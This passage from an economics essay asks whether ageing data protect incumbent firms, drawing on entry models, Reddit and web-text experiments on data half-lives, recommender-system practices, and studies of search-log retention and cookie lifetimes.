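Here d is what a payment next period is worth compared with the same payment today. Each gap is the incumbent's lead in learning after that many periods, with each firm's learning calculated as if it won every sale from now on. The weights add up to 1, so Δ is a weighted average of the present and all future gaps.

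Suppose that each year of sales adds 1 to a product's value through learning, up to a maximum of 5. The incumbent has reached 5 and the entrant starts at 0, so the gap starts at 5 and shrinks by 1 for each year the entrant sells. If d is 0.9, the entrant can win with a product that is better by Δ = 1.31, although the incumbent's data are worth 5, because the entrant can charge less at first and recover the money later. If d is 0.5, it needs an advantage of 4.03. How well data protect the incumbent therefore depends heavily on how long investors are willing to wait.

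If both products must be free, the entrant needs the full advantage of 5, because buyers compare only what the products are worth to them today. Hagiu and Wright assume that costs are high enough that even a subsidised price stays above zero. But many services central to the debate over data, such as search engines, are already free to users, so an entrant would have to pay people to use its product or pay somebody else to offer it to them.

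An entrant can also win, even with a slightly worse product and less data, if its learning curve ends higher than the incumbent's and both firms are patient enough. Δ is then negative, and the entrant can afford the larger subsidy because each new user is worth more to it. Hagiu and Wright give the example of an entrant with a better algorithm.

In this example, the gap closes because learning stops at 5, not because data age. Applying the same average to the gaps in the stock equation gives a rough idea of what ageing might add, assuming every record is worth the same to users. If δ is 0.5, an entrant that wins the whole flow of 10 from the start closes half of the gap each year, so the gaps are 20, 10, 5 and so on. With d at 0.9, their average is 3.6, or 18 per cent of the incumbent's present lead. If δ is 0.1, the average is 53 per cent of the lead. Hagiu and Wright did not prove that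 their condition holds when learning fades, so these figures only suggest that fast loss makes it much cheaper to subsidise entry.

The argument that data's loss of value opens markets is strongest here, but it requires an entrant that can win the incumbent's whole flow of data by making a better offer. Hagiu and Wright's model assumes this, since the winner of each period serves everyone and buyers have no brand loyalty. An entrant that could win only a tenth of the users with the same subsidy would remain in the last column of the table.

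Users' expectations can also protect an incumbent. Hagiu and Wright show that when a product improves from everyone's data and also adapts to each person, people want to settle on the product they expect others to choose. Switching later would mean training the new product from scratch, so these expectations matter even if both products are free. In the case they analyze, both firms start with no data. If everyone expects the incumbent to win, the entrant wins only if its standalone product is better by a certain margin. Drift in old data cannot reduce that margin, because the margin depends entirely on data that nobody has collected yet.

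A more recent model, in *A Theory of the Value of Data in Prediction* (Colla Rizzi, 2025), again includes a stock of data. An incumbent with a sales history competes over two periods with an entrant that has none, and both may charge negative prices. More history always increases the quality advantage the entrant needs to sell in both periods, but each addition increases it by less.

In one version of Colla Rizzi's formula, the variance in what consumers want is 1, data can explain half of it, and the second period is half as long as the first. The entrant then needs an advantage of 0.21 against an incumbent with one period of past sales, 0.39 against one with ten periods, and 0.44 against one with an unlimited history.

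Colla Rizzi's data do not age, but the figures can be used to estimate roughly how much ageing would matter. If drift reduced the value of an unlimited history to that of ten periods of current sales, the advantage the entrant needs would fall only from 0.44 to 0.39. To halve the barrier, drift would have to reduce the history's value to about one period of current sales. When returns to data diminish this quickly, adding records to an already long history protects the incumbent very little even if the records never age, so an entrant gains little when they do.

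Colla Rizzi concludes that entrants can overcome an incumbent's stock of data with better algorithms once the technology is mature. The model supports this less well than it might seem, because both firms use the same predictive technology. In the model, improvements available to both firms first raise and then lower the barrier to entry when the incumbent has a long history of data.

Colla Rizzi also finds that the incumbent keeps the market more often than is best for society. In Hagiu and Wright's basic model, by contrast, the firm that creates more value in the long run always wins. The number of periods seems to explain the difference. When Hagiu and Wright limit their game to a fixed number of periods, the incumbent with more data also wins too often if returns to data diminish. An entrant has less reason to spend money attracting users when it has less time to earn that money back.

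The possibility of subsidies also changes the effect of mandatory data sharing. Prüfer and Schottmüller find that competitors can keep a market from tipping by sharing their user information. In Hagiu and Wright's model, however, an entrant that expects to receive the incumbent's data has less reason to use subsidies to attract its own users.

In the example with a learning value of 5, suppose that the entrant is certain to receive the data after one period. In that case it offers no subsidy, and it can win before receiving the data only if its product is better by the full 5. Consumers gain from the sharing if the entrant's product advantage is less than 1.28. They lose if it is between 1.28 and 5, because without sharing the entrant would have competed harder for them immediately.

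### Buying data instead of users

An entrant that cannot attract enough users may be able to buy data instead. Hagiu and Wright mention VAAK, a Tokyo company that acquired 100,000 hours of shop surveillance footage and used it to train software to spot shoplifters. The purchase helped VAAK get started but did not protect it from later entrants, because other start-ups can get similar footage fairly easily. Spam filter providers can also buy suitable data cheaply, which helps to explain why there are dozens of them. But an entrant competing with TikTok's recommendations would find no good substitute for TikTok's data on what users like.

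The value of a data purchase depends on how long the data last. Suppose the entrant with a flow of 1 buys enough data to match the incumbent's stock. If δ is 0.5, its stock rises from 2 to 20, then falls to 11, 6.5 and 4.25 over the next three years. If δ is 0.05, its stock rises from 20 to 200 and is still 174 three years later. Where data age quickly, a single purchase gives the entrant perhaps a year in which its product is as good as the incumbent's. If it wins many users in that year, their data can replace what it bought, but otherwise it has to keep buying.

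Data in the same market may also lose value at different speeds. Hagiu and Wright argue that data often keep their value because of rare cases, such as a dust storm for a self-driving car or an unusual query for a search engine. Even a firm with many users encounters few such cases in a year, so an incumbent's stock of old records can give it an advantage, as with the shop's slow-selling products.

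Some products won't sell unless they handle these cases well. Hagiu and Wright give the example of driver-assistance systems, which may reach 90 per cent accuracy after moderate use but need far more data to reach 99 per cent. Most of the economic value may lie in that last improvement, because mistakes can kill people.

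## Experiments that train models on data of different ages

The rates of loss in the last section, between 5 and 50 per cent a year, were illustrations. To measure a real rate, researchers can train the same model on text from different years and test each version on newer text. Valavi and colleagues did this with Reddit posts and found that the posts lost about half their value in seven or eight years. When they measured topics separately, that time ranged from under three years to more than a hundred.

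### Reddit as a whole

The 2020 experiment covers posts and comments from 2006 to 2018. Valavi and colleagues left out those with a user score below 2 and split the rest by date, aiming for at least 100 million words in each period. Each period from 2012 onwards is one month. The site was smaller before then, so the earlier periods are longer, and the earliest runs from 2006 to 2009. They set aside some text from each period for testing and used the rest to make training sets of 1.25, 2.5, 5, 10, 20 and 40 million words.

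Valavi and colleagues used a small variant of GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, with 44.9 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained a separate copy on each training set to predict the next word, then tested each copy on every period, including its own.

Raw losses from different periods are not comparable. As Reddit grew, its users discussed more subjects in more styles, so the next word became harder to guess even for a model trained on text from the same month. Valavi and colleagues therefore drew a learning curve for each period, using models trained and tested on that period's text. From the curve, they could find how much current text would give the same loss as a given amount of older text. In their example, a model trained on 50 million older words does as well as one trained on 40 million current words, so the older words have an effectiveness of 0.8.

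The best model for a period was the one trained on text from that period. The 2006–2009 model predicted best until the end of 2009, when a model trained on text from the spring of 2010 overtook it. After seven to eight years, 100 megabytes of text (roughly 20 million words) was worth about 50 megabytes of current text. Datasets from different starting dates lost value along almost the same curve, so text from the site as a whole seems to have lost value at a fairly steady rate.

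Using a learning curve to infer dataset size from loss magnifies errors, because the curve flattens as datasets grow. Valavi and colleagues estimate that an error of 0.1 in the loss changes the equivalent size by about 5 megabytes when the loss is about 5, but by about 50 megabytes when it is about 4. Some datasets from 2017 and 2018 had estimated equivalent sizes larger than their actual sizes. The estimates are therefore least reliable for data that have lost little value. This is a problem for an entrant two or three years behind, which needs to know what fairly recent data are worth.

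By the same rough figures, halving a dataset's value raises a model's loss by only about 6 per cent. Cutting the data from 25 to 20 megabytes raises the loss from 5 to 5.1, or by 2 per cent, and three cuts of the same proportion leave about half the data. If a firm had only seven-year-old text, its model's loss would therefore be about 6 per cent higher than that of a firm with the same amount of new text.

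### Half-lives by topic

In the 2021 experiment, Valavi and colleagues applied the same method to separate Reddit forums, using 100-megabyte datasets. They fitted an exponential curve, e^(−μt), to the effectiveness of each forum's data, where t is the age of the data in years. The half-life is 0.693/μ, and the share of value lost each year is 1 − e^(−μ). They also tried a power law, but judged by eye that the exponential curve fitted better.

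| Forum | Half-life in years | Value lost each year |
|---|---|---|
| History | over 100 (estimate: 168.9) | 0.4% |
| Relationships | 66.7 | 1% |
| Movies | 26.5 | 3% |
| Food | 14.4 | 5% |
| Technology | 12.8 | 5% |
| Apple (the company) | 11.8 | 6% |
| All of Reddit | 8.2 | 8% |
| American football (NFL) | 6.9 | 10% |
| Music | 6.4 | 10% |
| Baseball | 5.7 | 12% |
| Politics | 4.6 | 14% |
| Basketball (NBA) | 3.7 | 17% |
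| Soccer | 3.0 | 21% |
| World news | 3.0 | 21% |
| Hockey | 2.8 | 22% |

If data lose value at a constant rate, an entrant that collects data as fast as a long-established incumbent reaches half the incumbent's stock after one half-life. That would take three years for world news and about eight for Reddit as a whole, but for the history forum it would take longer than investors would wait.

The longest half-lives are extrapolated from less than seven years of monthly data. At the estimated rate, discussions of history lost only 2 or 3 per cent of their value in that time. They may age much faster or slower over a century, but for business purposes they hardly age at all. Valavi and colleagues suggest this is because people in the history forum mostly discuss events far in the past.

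An average rate can also hide a sudden change. For example, old political discussions suddenly lost value before the 2016 American election. Discussions from October 2012 were worth least in February 2016, and Valavi and colleagues suspect that politics itself had changed drastically. A half-life of 4.6 years does not describe either the quiet years or the sudden fall. In a market like this, an incumbent could keep its advantage for several years and then lose most of it within months. A rival that started collecting data just after the fall would have missed little that was useful.

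Data may age faster when there are more new events. Basketball discussions lose value almost twice as fast as American football discussions, perhaps because basketball teams play 82 games a season and American football teams played 16 at the time. Baseball doesn't fit this explanation, because its teams play 162 games but its discussions have a longer half-life than basketball's. Valavi and colleagues suggest that this is because baseball players have longer careers, which is plausible, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result.

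Small differences in the table may be noise. Valavi and colleagues compared forums in pairs and found about ten groups of forums whose rates they could not tell apart. For example, the rates for economics and bitcoin did not differ significantly. The difference between history and hockey is much too large to be noise.

### What the half-lives leave out

Valavi and colleagues decided against studying firms such as Uber and the *New York Times* directly because the firms' customers and algorithms differ too much for a fair comparison, and because firms seldom give researchers their data. Reddit let them use one model on many topics, but forum posts are a poor substitute for purchases or taxi rides. The experiments also measure prediction loss, so they can't show whether customers would notice a difference or pay for it.

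Dataset size is another problem. Twenty million words is far less text than a large technology firm holds, and in theory larger datasets lose a greater share of their value. The half-lives in the table may therefore be too long for a large incumbent and too short for a small firm.

The model was tiny, and a larger one might learn more lasting patterns from old text, but research so far gives little support for this. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on language models trained on old Polish texts, reviews earlier work and reports that models do worse on text written after their training period, and that making them larger does not by itself fix this. Further training on newer text recovers only part of the loss.

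Each Reddit model was trained on text from a single period, whereas an incumbent can combine old text with new. This is the most important limit on applying the results to the question of entry.

### Combining old text with new

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, measured how data age and also tried combining data from different years. They used three collections of web pages, the longest covering 2013 to 2025, and trained a separate model on each year. Each model had 411 million parameters and learned from 8.2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), several hundred times the amount of text used to estimate the Reddit half-lives.

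Prediction loss rose smoothly with the number of years between the training text and the test text, and it rose more when a model predicted later text than when it predicted earlier text. These results confirm that web text ages, but Thomas and colleagues did not convert the losses into equivalent sizes, so there is no half-life to compare with Reddit's.

Some of the change came from how Common Crawl, the public web archive that supplied all three collections, gathered its pages. Common Crawl widened its coverage in 2017, and the number of websites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two. A firm's own records can age for similar reasons, for example if the firm redesigns its site or starts to attract a different kind of customer.

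Thomas and colleagues tested whether old text still helps by training one set of models on all the text up to a given year and another on only the last five years of that text. The models trained on recent text were usually better at predicting the next year's general web pages and medical abstracts. For scientific preprints, neither choice was clearly better. Thomas and colleagues still advise against discarding old text, and suggest that developers use less of it as it ages.

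The models all trained on the same number of tokens, so every old page replaced a newer one. This setup is realistic for a developer with more text than it can afford to train on. But a firm with few recent records can add its old ones without removing any new ones, and this experiment doesn't show how much it would gain.

A firm also needs recent data to decide how much history to use. Thomas and colleagues checked how often past test results correctly predicted which of the two training sets would be better for the following year. Results from the most recent year did so in 97 per cent of cases. On general web pages, five-year-old results did so in only 51 per cent of cases, about the same as chance.

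Recent records seem to be the better purchase when each record costs money to prepare. Thomas and colleagues gave a language model a fixed number of software vulnerability descriptions that experts had labelled by cause. With examples from only the latest year, the model's accuracy in the following year was on average 2.63 percentage points higher than with examples from all earlier years. Recent examples gave higher accuracy in every year and with every number of examples they tried. An entrant that pays for expert labels can therefore do well without buying labels for old data, at least in this field.

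Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, found that whether older data help a model depends on the subject. They updated language models month by month with web pages from May 2013 to July 2024. Some models trained only on each new month's pages, while others also reused pages from earlier months. Both groups trained on the same total amount of text.

The table shows their results for models with 3 billion parameters. Each figure is a model's excess error on text from later months, compared with a reference model trained on the whole period, so a negative figure means that the model beat the reference. The unit is the logarithm of perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text.

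| Text to predict | New month only | Half new, half older | All months so far equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 0.145 | 0.151 | 0.164 |
| Programming answers on Stack Overflow | 0.142 | 0.158 | 0.176 |
| Manuals for PyTorch | 0.175 | 0.189 | 0.238 |
| Manuals for NumPy | 0.065 | 0.044 | 0.041 |
| Answers to mathematics questions | 0.013 | −0.011 | −0.022 |

Old pages made predictions worse for PyTorch but better for NumPy, although both are software libraries for programmers. NumPy dates from 1995 and appears most in the early archives. PyTorch appeared in 2016, so earlier pages contain nothing about it. A record's age is only a rough guide to its current relevance, and a firm that deletes everything older than a certain date will lose some useful records.

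Even the models in the first column all started with 110 billion tokens of text from May 2013, a quarter of their total. The table therefore shows the effect of going back to old text repeatedly, which is less than the full effect of having it.

Li and colleagues also found that recent web pages contain a lot of old information. Their models often became best at predicting facts from a given month's Wikipedia several years after training on that month's pages, even when the training never returned to older pages. An entrant that copies the web today therefore gets many facts that were already online ten years ago. Records of behaviour are different, because this year's clicks do not include the clicks of ten years ago.

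Poorer prediction of words may also make little difference to performance on a commercial task. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) uses a market-prediction task to compare models whose training text ends in different years. Even the models with the earliest end dates did well. The up-to-date model still beat the average of the others, but by less than in an earlier study. One possible reason is that extra training on text from before 1999, which all the models received, made them more alike.

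### Clicks and purchases

Predictions of what people will click on can go out of date much sooner than predictions about text. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a recommendation system at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and claims that patterns in language and images barely change over centuries, while a user's interests can shift from one minute to the next. The Reddit results contradict the claim about language, but the *Monolith* experiments support frequently updating models that predict clicks.

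One experiment used seven days of advertising records from a public dataset. The researchers trained a model on the first five days and tested it on the last two, either leaving it unchanged or updating it as new clicks arrived. They measured AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen clicked ad above a randomly chosen unclicked one.

| Updates during the last two days | AUC, per cent |
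|---|---|
| None | about 79.4 |
| Every 5 hours | 79.66 |
| Every hour | 79.78 |
| Every 30 minutes | 79.80 |

Most of the gain came from updating at all, and going from hourly to half-hourly updates added only 0.02 points. In a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, continuous training improved AUC by 14 to 18 per cent over batch training. This effect is far larger, but its size depends on how out of date the batch-trained model was.

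The updated and unchanged models had both learned from the same five days, so the difference between them shows the value of adding new clicks. This is evidence that the flow of new data matters, but the experiment did not test whether old clicks are worthless.

Even within one system, some knowledge stays useful longer than the rest. ByteDance sends out new values every minute or so for the parameters that describe particular users and items, but updates the general parameters only once a day. The system can also drop users and videos that have been inactive for a set time. Liu and colleagues observe that these entries seldom help, often because the user has left or the video is out of date.

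Shopify, which runs software for online shops, makes a similar distinction between types of record. Its recommendation model predicts what a buyer will do next from that buyer's history. According to *Generative Search and Recommendation at Shopify* (2026), the company drops clicks after 30 days. After 90 days, it drops records of items that buyers put in a cart, marked as favourites or took to the checkout. It keeps purchases of any age. These limits are design choices, not measured half-lives, but they show that Shopify's engineers expect purchases to stay informative for longer than clicks. If they are right, ten years of sales records could give an incumbent a real advantage, even though its old clicks do not.

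Data on old behaviour can also stay useful after a firm stops training on it. *DIET* (2026) explains that large recommendation systems usually start each round of training with the parameters from the last one, so that they keep what they have learned about users' preferences. A firm could therefore delete its old logs and keep some of the benefit. But deleting them would make it harder to test new types of model, which engineers usually have to retrain on a large amount of past behaviour.

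Better methods can make up for some missing data. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) describes a model that combined decision trees with logistic regression, two standard prediction methods, and beat either one alone by more than 3 per cent. Anyone could copy the published method, though no entrant could have matched the data Facebook had from its over 750 million daily users at the time.

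### Film ratings and models of change

How long data stay useful also depends on the method used. In the late 2000s, Netflix ran a contest to improve its predictions of how viewers would rate films. Yehuda Koren, a member of the team then in the lead, studied how to handle changes in taste. Recommendation systems commonly ignore a user's older activity or give it less weight. The blog post *Time effects in recommendations* (2009) reports that Koren found this did not work well on the Netflix data, and that his predictions improved as he discounted old ratings less.

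Koren modelled how tastes changed over the whole period, so that he could discard the outdated part of an old rating and keep the rest. Suppose a viewer used to give films four stars on average and comedies five, but has since become stricter and now gives films three on average. The old five-star ratings are now too high, but a model that accounts for the one-star drop in the viewer's average can still learn from them that this viewer prefers comedies. Deleting the old ratings would lose that information.

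The result fits the theory that old data help most where current data are scarce. A single viewer rates few films in a year, so ignoring older ratings leaves little to learn from. The Reddit models had plenty of text from their own period, but no indication of when it was written, so they couldn't separate the outdated part of a post from the part that still held. A firm that records dates and models how its data change over time can probably get more from its old data than the Reddit half-lives suggest.

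This strengthens the case that old data can protect an incumbent, at least for services that depend on individual tastes. However, old ratings do not help with films that came out later.

### Speed of ageing by task

The experiments use different measures, so their results do not convert into a single rate. The table lists the experiments in rough order, from language tasks to records of behaviour.

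| Task | Measure | Speed of ageing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word, all of Reddit | Equivalent size of 100 megabytes | Half the value lost in 7 to 8 years | Valavi and colleagues |
| Predicting the next word, single Reddit forums | Fitted half-life | From 2.8 years (hockey) to over 100 (history) | Valavi and colleagues |
| Predicting general web pages and medical abstracts | Error in the following year | Last five years usually better than all years | Thomas and colleagues |
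| Predicting scientific preprints | Error in the following year | No clear difference between last five years and all years | Thomas and colleagues |
| Classifying software vulnerabilities | Accuracy in the following year | Latest year's labels better by 2.63 points than labels from all years | Thomas and colleagues |
| Predicting programming answers and PyTorch manuals | Error on later months | Fast enough that reusing old pages does harm | Li and colleagues |
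| Predicting mathematics answers and NumPy manuals | Error on later months | Slow enough that reusing old pages helps | Li and colleagues |
| Market prediction with language models | Lead of the up-to-date model over the average vintage | Slow, with good results even from the earliest models | *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* |
| Predicting clicks on ads | AUC over two days | About 0.4 points lost without half-hourly updates | Liu and colleagues |
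| Recommending products | Age limits chosen by engineers | 30 days for clicks, 90 for carts, favourites and checkouts, none for purchases | *Generative Search and Recommendation at Shopify* |
| Predicting film ratings | Accuracy with different discounts for age | Slow, with better results when old ratings count for more | *Time effects in recommendations* |

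## What happened when firms kept less history

A model's prediction error can rise without any user noticing. Between 2008 and 2011, two search engines changed how long they kept records of their users' searches. In *Search Engines and Data Retention*, Chiou and Tucker (2017) examined whether users then had more trouble finding what they wanted. They detected no effect, but most of their estimates are imprecise, and the two firms removed less from their records, and removed it later, than the study assumes.

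### Three changes at Yahoo and Bing

In April 2008, the Article 29 Working Party, a group of European data protection authorities, recommended that search engines keep their logs for a shorter time. That December, Yahoo announced it would cut its retention period from 13 months to 3. In January 2010, Microsoft announced a cut from 18 months to 6 for Bing. Yahoo then increased its period from 3 months to 18 in April 2011. Chiou and Tucker treat the two cuts as natural experiments because outside pressure prompted them. They use Yahoo's increase only as a check, since Yahoo made it for commercial reasons.

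Chiou and Tucker used data on people in the United Kingdom from Experian Hitwise, which combined internet providers' logs with records from volunteers. For each week, Hitwise listed the 20 sites that people most often visited straight after Google, Yahoo or Bing. Chiou and Tucker picked out the search sites on these lists. People who don't find what they want tend to search again, so more traffic from an engine to search sites suggests worse results. The average search site on the lists received 0.85 per cent of the clicks leaving an engine.

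Search habits change with the seasons and the news, so comparing results before and after a policy change could mislead. Chiou and Tucker therefore use difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change at engines that kept their policy from the change at the engine that changed its policy. Suppose the average share rises from 0.85 to 0.95 per cent at Yahoo and from 0.80 to 0.87 per cent at the other engines. The estimated effect is 0.10 − 0.07 = 0.03 percentage points. The method assumes that the average share would have changed by the same amount at every engine if none had changed its policy.

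For Bing, the regression is

share of clicks = β₀ + β₁ × (after × Bing) + engine + site + week + error.

The term "after × Bing" is 1 for clicks leaving Bing after the change and 0 for all others. The engine and site terms control for lasting differences between engines and between sites, and the week term controls for anything that affected every engine at once. The estimated effect is β₁, which should be positive after a cut in retention and negative after Yahoo's increase if old records help.

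| Change | Window | Estimate (standard error), percentage points | 95% interval, relative to the average of 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing, 18 to 6 months | 2 months | −0.052 (0.041) | −15% to +3% |
| | 4 months | −0.037 (0.098) | −27% to +18% |
| | 6 months | −0.046 (0.140) | −38% to +27% |
| Yahoo, 13 to 3 months | 2 months | −0.015 (0.122) | −30% to +26% |
| | 4 months | −0.123 (0.195) | −59% to +30% |
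| | 6 months | −0.173 (0.229) | −73% to +32% |
| Yahoo, 3 to 18 months | 2 months | 0.013 (0.121) | −26% to +29% |
| | 4 months | 0.065 (0.110) | −18% to +33% |
| | 6 months | 0.069 (0.104) | −16% to +32% |

None of the estimates differs significantly from zero. All of them have the opposite sign from the one expected if old records help, but this means little. The windows for each change overlap, so there are effectively only three separate tests, and all three would have this sign by chance one time in eight.

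### How large an effect could the study have missed?

For Bing over two months, the upper end of the 95 per cent interval is 1.96 standard errors above the estimate, or −0.0516 + 1.96 × 0.0405 = 0.028 percentage points. This is about 3 per cent of the average of 0.85, so the estimate rules out all but a very small rise in repeat searching. The upper end is a rise of 27 per cent for Bing over six months, and between 26 and 32 per cent for the estimates of Yahoo's cut. These percentages are approximate because 0.85 is the average for all three tests together. The true intervals may be wider, since Chiou and Tucker grouped their standard errors by search site, and such errors tend to be too small when there are few groups.

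Chiou and Tucker write that the likely economic effects are small. Their estimates are small, but the intervals around them include large effects. The Yahoo figures can't rule out that users had to repeat their searches a quarter more often, which would be a serious problem for a search engine.

The study's estimates can't rule out a moderate effect. On the flat learning curve from the statistical theory, with b at 0.1, going from 13 months of records to 3 would raise the excess loss by about 16 per cent, even if the old records were as good as new ones. If repeat searching rose by the same percentage, the study would probably have missed it.

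### What the firms removed, and when

The two-month estimate for Bing is the only precise one, but it probably doesn't test the effect of keeping less history. Microsoft announced in January 2010 that it would introduce the new policy "over the next 12 to 18 months", or by some time between January and July 2011. Chiou and Tucker's longest window ends in July 2010, when Microsoft may not yet have removed anything extra from its logs.

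The policy was also narrow. Microsoft would delete the IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection, after six months, but it would keep the cookie IDs that link searches from one browser for 18 months. The Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, wrote in *Microsoft to delete full Search IP addresses after 6 months* that search engines do not need old IP addresses to improve their results, because they can work out a user's rough location immediately. If so, there was no reason to expect the change to make Bing worse.

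Yahoo's cut went further, but it too left most of each record in place. According to The Register's *Yahoo! mocks Google Privacy Theatre* (2008), Yahoo planned to do the following after 90 days:

- delete the last part of the IP address;
- replace account names and cookie IDs with scrambled codes, and delete half of each account code;
- filter card numbers, social security numbers and uncommon names out of the queries.

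Yahoo would still have a record that somebody had typed "download windows" and which page that person had opened, so a program that learns which results people choose for a given query would lose almost nothing. Yahoo would mainly lose some of its ability to connect old searches to a particular person. It planned to start the change in January 2009 and finish across all its services in mid-2010, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Yahoo rolls out new data-retention policy*. The longest window for this test ends in June 2009, about a year before the planned finish.

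The test of Yahoo's increase has worse timing problems. ClickZ's *Yahoo Flips Decision on Data Retention Time* reported that Yahoo expected the longer period to take effect in mid-to-late July 2011, so the two-month window closed before the change was due. On 3 August, Bing began to supply Yahoo's unpaid search results in the UK, according to Search Engine Watch's *Bing now powers Yahoo organic search results in 6 more countries* (2011). Yahoo therefore had at most about three weeks in which it both kept records for longer and ranked its own British results. Because the extra records also took time to accumulate, Yahoo had only about six months of full records by October, not 18, if it kept to its schedule.

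The comparison engines also changed how long they kept data. Chiou and Tucker write that Google did not change its policy, but in September 2008 Google announced in *Another step to protect user privacy* that it would anonymise IP addresses after 9 months instead of 18. This probably mattered little because, as the digital rights group EFF noted, Google left cookies on the longer schedule. Yahoo is a bigger problem as a comparison for Bing because it was still phasing in its own shorter retention period at the time. If shorter retention made Yahoo's results worse too, comparing Bing with Yahoo would hide part of the harm.

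Only Yahoo's 2008 retention cut had clearly begun during the study, and it removed identifiers from old records but kept the records. An entrant is in a different position because it has no old records.

### Caveats, funding and Yahoo's reversal

Chiou and Tucker acknowledge that their measure may miss finer differences in quality, since a user who gets slightly worse results may scroll further or settle for a less suitable page. They also note that old logs may help engines test new algorithms or detect fraud. They could not observe long-term effects, partly because Yahoo reversed its policy.

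They also point out that neither firm led the market. Google, which had 93 per cent of British searches, was still using 13 months of user data for ranking when its American antitrust case came to trial. Losing records should hurt a small engine more than Google if the small engine is on a steeper part of the learning curve, but it may also be less able to use old records.

One of Chiou and Tucker's explanations for finding no effect is that old data help little with current news, which fits what is known about drift. Another is that many searches are unique. In an earlier version (2014), they put the proportion at 80 per cent. In the 2017 version, they write instead that 20 per cent of each day's Google searches are ones Google has not received in the previous 90 days. The 2017 figure seems to count against this explanation, because a three-month log has no record of a phrase that nobody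 has typed for 90 days, but a 13-month log might.

The estimates are the same in both versions. Chiou and Tucker (2021) published the study under the same title as a chapter in Evans, Fels and Tucker's *The Evolution of Antitrust in the Digital Era*, which Tucker co-edited. The study had no outside funding, but Tucker discloses that Google and the advertising group WPP, among others, have paid for some of her other research.

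A Yahoo spokesperson said that the company's short retention policy "has begun to limit how dynamic we can be", according to the trade publication ClickZ's *Yahoo Hopes Data Retention Change Will Stop Search Share Bleeding*. The Los Angeles Times' *Yahoo to keep records of users' search engine queries* (2011) reported that Yahoo's share of American searches had fallen from 20 per cent in late 2008 to 16 per cent in March 2011. Many other things could explain that decline, and a firm that wants to keep more data has an obvious reason to blame its privacy policy.

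Yahoo gave up a policy that had won it praise in order to keep longer records, so it presumably expected some benefit. Its trust officer, Anne Toth, spoke of personalised services such as shopping recommendations and news pages, which depend on knowing what the same person did before. The benefit was probably not better search ranking, because Microsoft already supplied Yahoo's American search results.

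### What advertisers pay for a longer history

Advertising gives a more direct measure of what such personal histories are worth. Websites store cookies, small files with an identifying number, in a user's browser so that advertisers can recognise the browser later and record what its user does over time. In *Economic consequences of online tracking restrictions*, Miller and Skiera (2023) followed 54,127 cookies through about 128 million auctions on a large European advertising exchange between 2014 and 2016. Advertisers bid for each chance to show a user an ad, so the winning price indicates what that user is worth to them.

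Miller and Skiera estimated how each cookie's average daily price changed as the cookie aged, allowing for differences in the type and position of the ads. The price rose significantly for 13 per cent of cookies, fell significantly for 8 per cent and showed no clear trend for the other 80 per cent. The cookies with rising prices were worth €10.53 each over their lifetimes, about four times the average, and received more than half of all the ads.

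A longer history doesn't always raise the price advertisers pay to reach a user. Someone may want to rent a car for one weekend and then no longer interest rental firms. Advertisers may also learn that a user clicks on ads but never buys.

Miller and Skiera then simulated legal limits on a cookie's lifetime. When a cookie reaches the limit, the browser deletes it, the user gets a new one, and the price returns to its starting level. In their example, a cookie earns 9 cents on its first day and one cent more each day after that, for a total of $4.29 over 22 days. With a ten-day limit, the price returns to 9 cents on days 11 and 21, and the total falls by about a third, to $2.89.

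| Limit on cookie lifetime | Cookies that end sooner anyway | Loss in total value of all cookies |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 45% | 13.9% |
| 90 days | 52% | 13.1% |
| 360 days | 72% | 8.5% |
| 720 days | 85% | 5.4% |

A second sample of 44,400 cookies gave nearly the same losses. Miller and Skiera describe their figures as upper bounds, because advertisers that pay less for some ads may spend the money on others. A general rise in ad prices would also look like a return on longer histories, because cookies age as the calendar advances. Miller and Skiera can't easily separate the two effects with one price trend per cookie.

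Miller and Skiera report a similar result from an earlier study by Howard Beales and Jeffrey Eisenach, in which advertisers paid 2 to 15 cents more per thousand ads for each extra month of a cookie's age.

These results are fairly encouraging for an entrant. Even if advertisers could never follow a cookie for more than 30 days, publishers would keep at least 86 per cent of the revenue. Users also delete nearly three quarters of cookies within a year, so an incumbent that has tracked browsers for ten years has a ten-year record of very few of them. But its lead lasts longer with the most valuable users, because cookies with rising prices survive for 633 days on average.

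The simulation covers only the length of each user's history. Its advertisers still have everything else they learned from older data, including any models they trained, but an entrant would not.

Miller and Skiera contrast their result with Chiou and Tucker's, and suggest that history matters less in search because a query already states what the user wants. That is a good reason to expect a difference. Someone who types "cheap flights to Rome" tells the search engine more than months of browsing records could, whereas an advertiser has little information about a newspaper reader besides their browsing history.

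The two studies are compatible. An 8.5 per cent rise in repeat searching lies well inside every interval for Yahoo's cut in retention. The studies also measure different things, and an 8.5 per cent rise in repeat searching is not equivalent to an 8.5 per cent loss of advertising revenue.

### What privacy limits cost

Chiou and Tucker conclude that limits on retention may harm firms and users less than people think. The evidence supports this for the partial anonymisation that Yahoo and Microsoft promised, but that kind also protects privacy least. In a letter to Yahoo, the Article 29 Working Party (2010) wrote that deleting part of the personal data in search logs "does not constitute true anonymisation". Even if a firm replaces names and addresses with codes, the searches linked to one code can show who made them. Chiou and Tucker mention the case of AOL, which released the queries of 658,000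 users under code numbers. Reporters identified one user, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, from her searches.

Google's logs had a similar weakness. *An Analysis of Google Logs Retention Policies* reports that one user's queries could be separated from another's even after Google's strongest anonymisation. The links between a person's searches make the logs useful for personalisation but also create the privacy risk. A rule that broke those links would protect people better and would probably hurt firms more, but neither Yahoo nor Bing tested such a rule.

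Miller and Skiera estimate that limiting cookies to a one-year lifetime in the European Union would cost publishers up to €904 million a year, or about €2 per internet user. They did not measure what users would gain in privacy.

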